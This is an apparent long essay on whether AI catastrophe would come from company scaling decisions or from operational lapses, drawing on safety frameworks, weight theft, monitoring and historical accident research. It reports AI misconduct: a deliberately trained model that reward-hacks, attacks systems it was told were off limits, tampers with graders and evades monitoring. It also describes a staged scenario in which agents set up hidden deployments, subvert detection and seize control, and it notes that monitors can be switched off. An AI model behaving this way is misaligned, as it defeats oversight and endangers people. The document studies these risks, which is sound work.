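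The main AI companies have written rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that are meant to make leaders slow down when a model becomes too dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use such frameworks to identify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and then use test results to decide whether to continue developing or deploying a model.

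Nolan reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest tier, "Critical", until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune in July that the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI later graded Astra Critical and released it after adding safeguards.

That sequence is consistent with the pledge as Nolan describes it, because OpenAI promised to wait only until its controls were good enough. But OpenAI decided both when the model had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were adequate. Although a rule like this forces leaders to stop and look at the evidence, and makes that evidence embarrassing to ignore, they still make the decision.

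Competition makes such rules hardest to keep when a rival is less careful. If a company may relax its safeguards once somebody else has released an equally dangerous model, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. The company can reasonably argue that one more dangerous model may add little risk when the first is already available. But the first developer can use the same argument if it expects a rival to launch next month. A company that keeps its safeguards avoids this problem, but it falls behind its rivals and may lose influence over the rest of the industry.

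### Withholding Mythos

The clearest case of a company holding back a finished model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Selling access to the public would have given criminals the same ability, so Anthropic offered the model only to selected companies.

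Restricting the release of Mythos was a real sacrifice, because Anthropic could have sold a model that was unusually good at valuable work. But Anthropic had already made the scaling decision to train the model, and from then on safety depended on the access controls that the Discord group reportedly got past.

Holding back Mythos also didn't stop Anthropic from training more models. By the summer it had Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and this time the US government intervened. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch and divide access into restricted tiers. Within about four months, withholding a powerful model had gone from one company's choice to something the government could require, though Nolan says the government acted with few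 rules and little transparency.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon become automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

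A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The list had grown to 1,324 signatories when Willison wrote about it on 2 August.

Many of the signatories make scaling decisions themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. Support among ordinary staff is harder to judge. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed.

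The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz considers this a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the problem. He objected in particular to its promise of time to "develop security measures", because he thinks human security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligent system. In his view, better operations can't make up for a decision to build such a system.

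### Proposals for agreed limits

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

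Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. In the same article, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

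OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower for better models. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

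Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives the details:

- **Missed progress:** Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
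- **Gaming:** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, at almost no cost.
- **Misdirected effort:** Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

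Kaplan suggested also tracking the fully trained model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, among other difficulties. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They thought it could be part of a better system.

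According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also pointed out that companies held at a limit could spend the wait finding better ways to train models. A pause in one kind of scaling might then end with a larger jump.

Pachocki and Kaplan both published figures that let rivals compare progress. Armstrong and colleagues found in their race model that such information can make a race more dangerous, which is another reason for care. But companies need measurements to check that an agreed limit is being kept, and Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Sharing the figures makes most sense as part of an agreement that binds everyone who sees them.

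### Whether leaders have a real choice

If competition is this strong, blaming company leaders may seem unfair. A chief executive who refuses to train a dangerous model may fall behind a competitor who trains one, or be replaced by someone willing to do it. By this argument, the market, or the governments that failed to regulate it, would have caused the catastrophe.

The two-team case shows how strong this argument can be. Both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team switched to total safety and the other kept its level the same, the risk would fall only to about 44%. The careful team would win only one race in eight, and its expected payoff would halve from 0.25 to 0.125. If both teams chose total safety, the risk would be zero and each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5, but each could then do slightly better by choosing less safety.

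Real companies have more freedom than these teams. Anthropic withheld Mythos, and OpenAI delayed work on Astra and paused training after the summer's incidents. In their November article, Altman and Brockman said that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei has written that Anthropic repeatedly gave up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition leaves companies no choice.

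The race model can explain some of this freedom. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level in proportion to its lead. With e = 1, a team ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one ahead by 0.8 chooses 0.8. A company therefore has much more room to delay when it has a comfortable lead than when a rival is close behind.

But the delays so far have mostly been short. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and released Astra about four weeks after warning that it might reach the Critical tier. The pauses also followed frightening incidents, which may not precede every dangerous decision. None of these cases involved a company pausing for years while a rival overtook it. When Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies in September, Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears,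 pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement might be difficult.

Leaders can also add to the competition they complain about. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to spread them. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. If he is right, some of the competitive pressure on a company results from its own earlier scaling decisions.

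How much responsibility leaders bear therefore depends on what would have prevented the catastrophe. If another month of testing would have revealed the danger, the leaders who launched early could have waited, since companies have already accepted delays of that length. If the only safe course was to stop for ten years, a single company could have done little except leave the race. The decision to stop would then have belonged to the leading companies together or to governments. Governments have shown that they can act. The US government made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI's competitors were still in the race.

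## How leaks, weak security and careless testing could lead to catastrophe

In the race models, each company delivers exactly the level of safety its leaders choose. In practice, a company may deliver less because someone steals or exposes an AI model's weights, a training defect gives the model dangerous tendencies, or a test or containment system fails. These lapses would lead to catastrophe only if several other things then went wrong, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

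### Stealing a model

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, whereas generating a thousand words with such a model cost less than a cent. Besides the weights, a thief needs only suitable computers and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

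RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or seizing the building by force. They found real examples of the vast majority of these methods. A $180 USB cable, for instance, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers also defined five security levels (SLs), each based on which attackers it would probably stop.

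| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

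According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Among other requirements, a company would have to keep stored weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Engineers also still had to work out how to protect the copies that serve customers. There is now a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for data centres. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

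A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another, because a thief needs only one way in. If there are nine independent ways to steal a model and each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Closing one of them reduces this only to about 34%.

### What companies protect against

Anthropic's published standard for protecting weights falls short of SL4, and probably of SL3. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company aims to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". These insiders have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, so they are the employees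 best placed to steal a model. Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

Many of Anthropic's controls make stealing model weights slower and easier to notice. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, and the security team would have that long to react. Another control requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights.

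According to a security blogger in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's security standard still excluded state attackers in August, and the company said no frontier developer could yet keep them out. Anthropic expects security to get harder because it uses computers from a growing number of suppliers, whose security varies, and because attackers are improving faster than defenders. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off easier ways to misuse or copy a model.

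These exclusions affect how to classify a theft. If a foreign intelligence service stole Claude's weights, it would be mainly the result of a scaling decision, because Anthropic's leaders trained the model knowing that they couldn't protect it from states. A theft by an ordinary criminal gang would count as an operational lapse.

### Leaks so far

By 2024, RAND had counted one clear case and one arguable case of a permanent leak of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither was capable of causing a catastrophe, and anyone can now download much stronger models.

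The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Both gave people improper access to its models but not to the weights. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's use of Mythos, which also reportedly involved a contractor, although the published details differ.

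In the other lapse, the biological weapons filters didn't run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

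Anthropic later used another of its models to search the old conversations, and the search flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

For this lapse to cause a catastrophe, one of the 50,000 would have had to want a biological weapon, get good advice from the model over weeks, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. None of them seems to have wanted one, which was due to luck or the rarity of such people rather than the filters. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. It also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

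We know about these cases because Anthropic published them. The Next Web noted that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the cases don't show that Anthropic is more careless than other companies.

### Why stronger models need stronger security

RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do, which AI is changing. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had gone through a security review, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

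GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get all the way through a previous AISI network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

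The test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate assessment by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the company's easy challenges in finding unknown flaws and 39% of its hard ones, but none of those rated "Elite". Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result by telling organisations to reassess their defences, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

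An AI company therefore needs better security each time it trains a more capable model. The new model is more valuable to thieves, and it may try to break out. Outside attackers also get stronger, because AI lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, as Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A security programme that met SL3 last year might meet only SL2 this year, even if nobody has neglected it.

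### From theft to mass harm

A theft becomes a catastrophe only if somebody who ends up with the model wants to cause mass harm or loses control of it. The most common reason this doesn't happen is probably that the ability to steal a model and the desire to cause mass harm seldom go together. States are the most able to steal weights, but they usually want a military or commercial advantage and have good reasons not to start a pandemic. The groups most willing to kill at random can seldom break into a well-defended company. The stolen model also has to offer something that free models don't, and that advantage fades with time.

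If the thief published the weights, the few people who want mass harm would have them too. A theft could also do damage without any misuse, because in the race model a company's lead gives it room to be cautious, and the theft could erase that lead.

Rivals can catch up without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal research methods and know-how. A brief conversation is enough to pass on some of these secrets, so limits on how fast data can leave a building don't protect them.

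### Defects in training

A mistake in training can produce a dangerous model that nobody meant to build. In an early example from 2019, a bug flipped the sign of the reward OpenAI was using to train GPT-2. The model was learning from a score that combined a prediction of how highly people would rate its text with a penalty for drifting away from natural language. Reversing only the rating would probably have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The model learned to write good English that people would rate as badly as possible. Because the raters' instructions told them to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else.

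The researchers later suggested giving raters a way to stop a training run, like the cord that Toyota workers pull to halt an assembly line. The problem was obvious to anyone who looked at the output, and GPT-2 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. A defect is more dangerous in a capable model that behaves well whenever anyone checks it.

Anthropic deliberately created a model like that in 2026. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on a model the size of Claude Opus, using 80 of Anthropic's real training environments, each made up of a task and the software that scores it. In these 80, Anthropic had either caught models cheating during real training runs or found in reviews that they could cheat. The researchers wanted to know what a model might be like if the company had put less effort into removing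 such flaws.

They named the resulting model Hacker-Opus and tested it in simulations based on that summer's incidents. Another AI model generated the computer systems' responses, so none of the attacks reached a real target.

- In one simulation, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet but that everything outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real.
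- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, it stole passwords, moved from machine to machine and tried to take over the software that graded its work.
- In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site seemed real and then attacked it to get the answers.

Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader, and to keep trying to get around safety monitoring.

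The same model never made an unauthorised attack before its training on the flawed environments. The researchers also ran several of Anthropic's public models through the simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The before-and-after comparison shows that the extra training caused the change, but not whether the cause was the cheating or simply the amount of reinforcement learning. The public models help to settle this because they had also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, but in environments that Anthropic had tried to keep free of such flaws. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents.

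Hacker-Opus seemed to pursue only a high score on its current task. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond that task. A model with such short-term aims is unlikely to spend months preparing to seize power. But the same trait makes the defect hard to find, because Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader. The researchers wrote that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly reveal the problem. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of the misalignment behind the summer's real incidents.

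Anthropic has caught some training defects early. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. It missed other defects, partly because reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and partly because, by the spring, new environments were arriving faster than Anthropic could vet them.

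The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, in some training runs. That can teach a model to hide its reasoning. This defect is particularly worrying because it weakens one of the main ways to find other defects.

A training defect could lead to catastrophe if it got through reviews and tests and the model had enough ability and access to do irreversible damage. The model would probably also need an aim that lasted beyond a single task, which Hacker-Opus lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence for dangerous accidents, such as an attack on a hospital's computers to obtain an answer key, but weaker evidence for a takeover. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, and a different defect might produce a more persistent aim.

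### Hidden copies inside a company

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, has described how a failure of containment could grow into a permanent loss of control. She took part in an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together to cheat and looked for ways to falsify their own records. Her scenario begins with a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run on the company's computers without the company's knowledge.

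1. Agents set up a hidden deployment that keeps running after their assigned tasks end.
2. They break into the systems whose job is to detect and remove it.
3. The company notices nothing, and keeps adding computers and training more capable models.
4. The hidden agents recruit the newer models and try to give them the same aims. The newer models are better at hiding and expanding the deployment.
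5. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively control the company and the development of future systems.
6. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on the same systems, so the agents can seize power.

In late August 2026, Cotra estimated that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step by the end of February 2027. She also wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover.

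Some readers thought Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months. One listed ways it might happen, including superhuman nanotechnology, a robot coup and biological weapons, and objected that most wouldn't be available so soon. Her estimate covers only the first step, as she made clearer in a revision. The objection still applies to the last step, because she says little about how control of a company would turn into control of an army.

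Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on computers with no internet connection. This is sensible for tests, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to work that way by default. But it wouldn't prevent a rogue deployment by the agents that staff use every day, which need access to the company's code and computers to be useful.

A third reader doubted that the agents were "rogue". They might only have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and hidden information or influenced the grader because it helped them do so. Hacker-Opus fits this description. If this reader is right, agents would have little reason to maintain a hidden deployment after their tasks ended, and Cotra's chain would fail at its first step. But Cotra reports that agents in the attack sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which an agent interested only in its own score wouldn't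 do.

### Whether anyone would notice

The first two steps of Cotra's scenario depend on how closely a company watches its own models. For much of 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

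Even a low rate of checking can catch a long operation. Suppose a monitor checks each action with probability p and recognises a harmful one with probability q. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n harmful actions is

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2% and q = 50%, the monitor has about a 10% chance of catching an operation of 100 harmful actions, and a 63% chance if there are 1,000. With p = 25% and the same q, it has a 74% chance of catching an operation of just ten harmful actions. The values of q and n are illustrative. The formula overstates the chance of detection if agents can switch the monitor off, and Anthropic admitted that there were simple ways to do that.

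An incident at Anthropic shows how a hidden deployment might start by accident. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and might not have noticed them otherwise. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

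After the summer's incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. It also built a filter that can block an agent's attempt to escape from a test before the command runs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

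Anthropic's rating and Cotra's estimate are closer than they look, since a model that could hide a deployment might never try. A hidden deployment would also have to survive for a long time, through new models, security reviews and equipment changes, before it controlled anything important. Anyone who found it during that time could shut it down. This is probably the stage at which a catastrophe is most likely to be prevented, but that depends on people continuing to understand the company's systems. If AI agents maintain the monitors as well as everything else, a longer wait gives the company less protection.

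Testing can also fail when nothing escapes. Leaders rely on test results when they decide what to release, and a test is of little use if the model has already seen it. The Next Web reported that some evaluations at Anthropic leaked into the training data. If an error like that made a dangerous model look safe, leaders could reasonably decide to release it, with disastrous results. The main cause would be the testing error, even though leaders had approved the release.

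### Moderately capable AI and incompetent institutions

Cotra's agents have to outwit a company that is trying to control them. Ihor Kendiukhov thinks researchers pay too much attention to such contests. In most published scenarios, the defenders are fairly competent, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. He asks instead whether a moderately capable AI could cause a catastrophe in a world that responds badly to new technology.

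The AI systems Kendiukhov has in mind are slightly better than people at the relevant work, but they can't rapidly improve themselves. In one of his examples, they develop a supervirus with the help of human sympathisers. The work is slow and takes many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The people who are worried can't stop it, and those who could are busy, believe interested parties who call the danger exaggerated, or are helping. He doubts that our society is competent enough to catch these systems.

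One reader replied that incompetence would also get in the way of AI development, which depends on many things working. For example, AI might become good at hacking but remain poor at maintaining secure code. The internet would fill with scams and viruses, researchers could no longer trust their software, and nobody would be sure which chip designs were sound. Such failures would build up gradually. The reader thought many would be large enough to shut down chip factories or laboratories but small enough to leave survivors, so AI progress would stop before the damage was total. Another reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov agreed that most scenarios in which humanity survives probably include something like that.

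The reply is persuasive about a slow decay of computer systems but less so about a supervirus, which could spread within weeks and wouldn't need working computers once released. It is also mainly an argument against extinction. A disaster that closed the world's chip factories might well kill millions of people, which would meet Chin's definition of a catastrophe.

Kendiukhov's argument only partly supports the operations view, because officials' failure to stop the virus project would be an operational lapse if they tried and bungled it, but a decision if they read the warnings and chose to do nothing.

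## How management decisions produce operational failures

Management decisions contribute to many operational lapses. For example, if a manager halves the time for checking a sandbox, a hurried engineer is more likely to leave a network connection open by mistake. If most lapses happen this way, the two views partly describe the same failures at different stages, and counting lapses as a separate cause gives decisions too little weight. Accident researchers have argued over this since the 1980s, mostly using evidence from disasters in other industries.

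### Hidden weaknesses and the last mistake

The psychologist James Reason became interested in everyday errors in the early 1970s, when he absent-mindedly spooned cat food into a teapot (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). By the end of the 1980s he was studying disasters. His 1990 paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error or a broken rule that does immediate harm, usually by someone on the front line, such as a pilot or a control room operator. A latent failure is an earlier decision or action whose damage stays hidden until something else goes wrong. Designers, executives, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to cause one.

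Reason later switched to the term "latent conditions" on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can create a hidden weakness without being a mistake. For example, an AI company may have good reasons to rent computers from a second supplier, even though this gives a thief another way in.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, after it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Leaving the doors open was an active failure, but the crew were also overworked and short-staffed, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight timetable for docking at Dover.

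Reason thought that managers would tend to favour production over safety even if they cared about both, because spending on production has fairly predictable results and good news about output arrives quickly. The benefit of spending on safety is mostly accidents that don't happen, which are hard to see. In an AI company, a new set of training tasks might raise a model's test scores within days, while nobody can point to the escape that an extra week of checking prevented.

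Reason supported his argument with a US nuclear industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at power plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes and classed 52% as human performance problems and 33% as design deficiencies. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total, which matches the share the analysts attributed to failure to follow procedures.

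These figures suggest that operators seldom cause the initial problem, but they are weaker evidence that executives do. Poor planning, poor supervision and bad policy together also account for only about 8% of all causes. Faulty procedures and documents account for about 22%, but the people who wrote them may have had plenty of time and money, so these faults may not trace back to executives. In his paper, Reason simply assumes that latent failures come mainly from senior decision makers' errors.

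### Accidents that no manager could prevent

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure spreads before anyone can step in. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown the operators that an important valve was closed. Safety reviewers are unlikely to think of every combination like that.

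Perrow's theory supports the decision view, but on different grounds from Reason's. If managers can't prevent lapses, the most important choice is whether to build the system. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Other sociologists replied that some organisations, such as those running aircraft carriers and air traffic control, carry out dangerous, complicated operations for years with very few serious errors. If these researchers are right, managers have a lot of control over how often lapses happen, and a dangerous system may be tolerable if it is well managed.

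AI companies resemble Perrow's worst case in some respects. Hundreds of agents working together can behave in ways nobody predicted and act faster than people can follow. But a company can loosen the coupling, for instance by making agents wait for approval before they use a new system. Aircraft carriers had decades of practice with technology that changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their most important technology every few months.

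### The changing verdict on Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its turbine generator. That August, Soviet scientists explained the accident in Vienna, and an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report on their account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the official Soviet position was that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned the reactor's drawbacks into a disaster.

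After reading two later Soviet investigations, the advisory group put much more weight on the reactor's design in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). Operators normally shut a reactor down by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. At Chernobyl, each rod had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. Reinserting a fully withdrawn rod first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the nuclear reaction there. The emergency shutdown could therefore make an unstable reactor more dangerous, and the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

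The group also cleared the operators of some of the charges against them. The Soviet experts had said the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. The operators were supposed to keep at least a set number of control rods' worth of neutron absorption in the core, but the instrument that calculated it was about 50 metres from their controls and took 10 to 15 minutes per reading.

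The group still thought the operators had behaved badly in many respects. When they couldn't bring the reactor up to the 700 megawatts the test required, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200.

Engineers had noticed the problem with the rods at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told the operators of similar reactors that it would restrict how far they could withdraw the rods, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The advisory group called it "reprehensible" that such a defect had been known for so long without anyone fixing it.

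In the terms of the AI debate, this was an operational lapse, because the organisation failed to do what it had said it would do, though it happened in an engineering office three years before the explosion. The Soviet authorities had also approved a reactor that fell short of many of their own design requirements, which was more like a release decision. So even when the blame moves from operators to people higher up, the cause may still be a lapse rather than a decision. The group traced the accident to a poor "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, a phrase that covers both.

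### Challenger and the pressure to launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a disaster that happened without competitive pressure, because the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA was under a great deal of pressure from other sources. According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA projected in 1985 that it would fly 24 missions a year by 1990. It hadn't provided the resources for this, and the nine missions it flew in 1985 already strained its staff and equipment. In its recommendations, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle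 for "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Congress and the White House also wanted launch prices that could compete internationally. Challenger is therefore a poor example of an accident in an unhurried organisation, although NASA wasn't racing a rival to a single prize as the teams in the race models are.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because they feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

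The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and found that NASA had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and had accepted a little more of it each time, until damage that should have grounded the shuttle seemed normal. She called this the "normalisation of deviance". She rejected the explanation that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. They had followed NASA's procedures, but years of small judgements had made the procedures unreliable.

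*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume of NASA history, describes how Vaughan extended the argument to the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. She held that in both cases, earlier decisions by politicians combined with those of NASA's engineers and managers to produce disaster. Poor communication between layers of NASA's administration made the problem worse.

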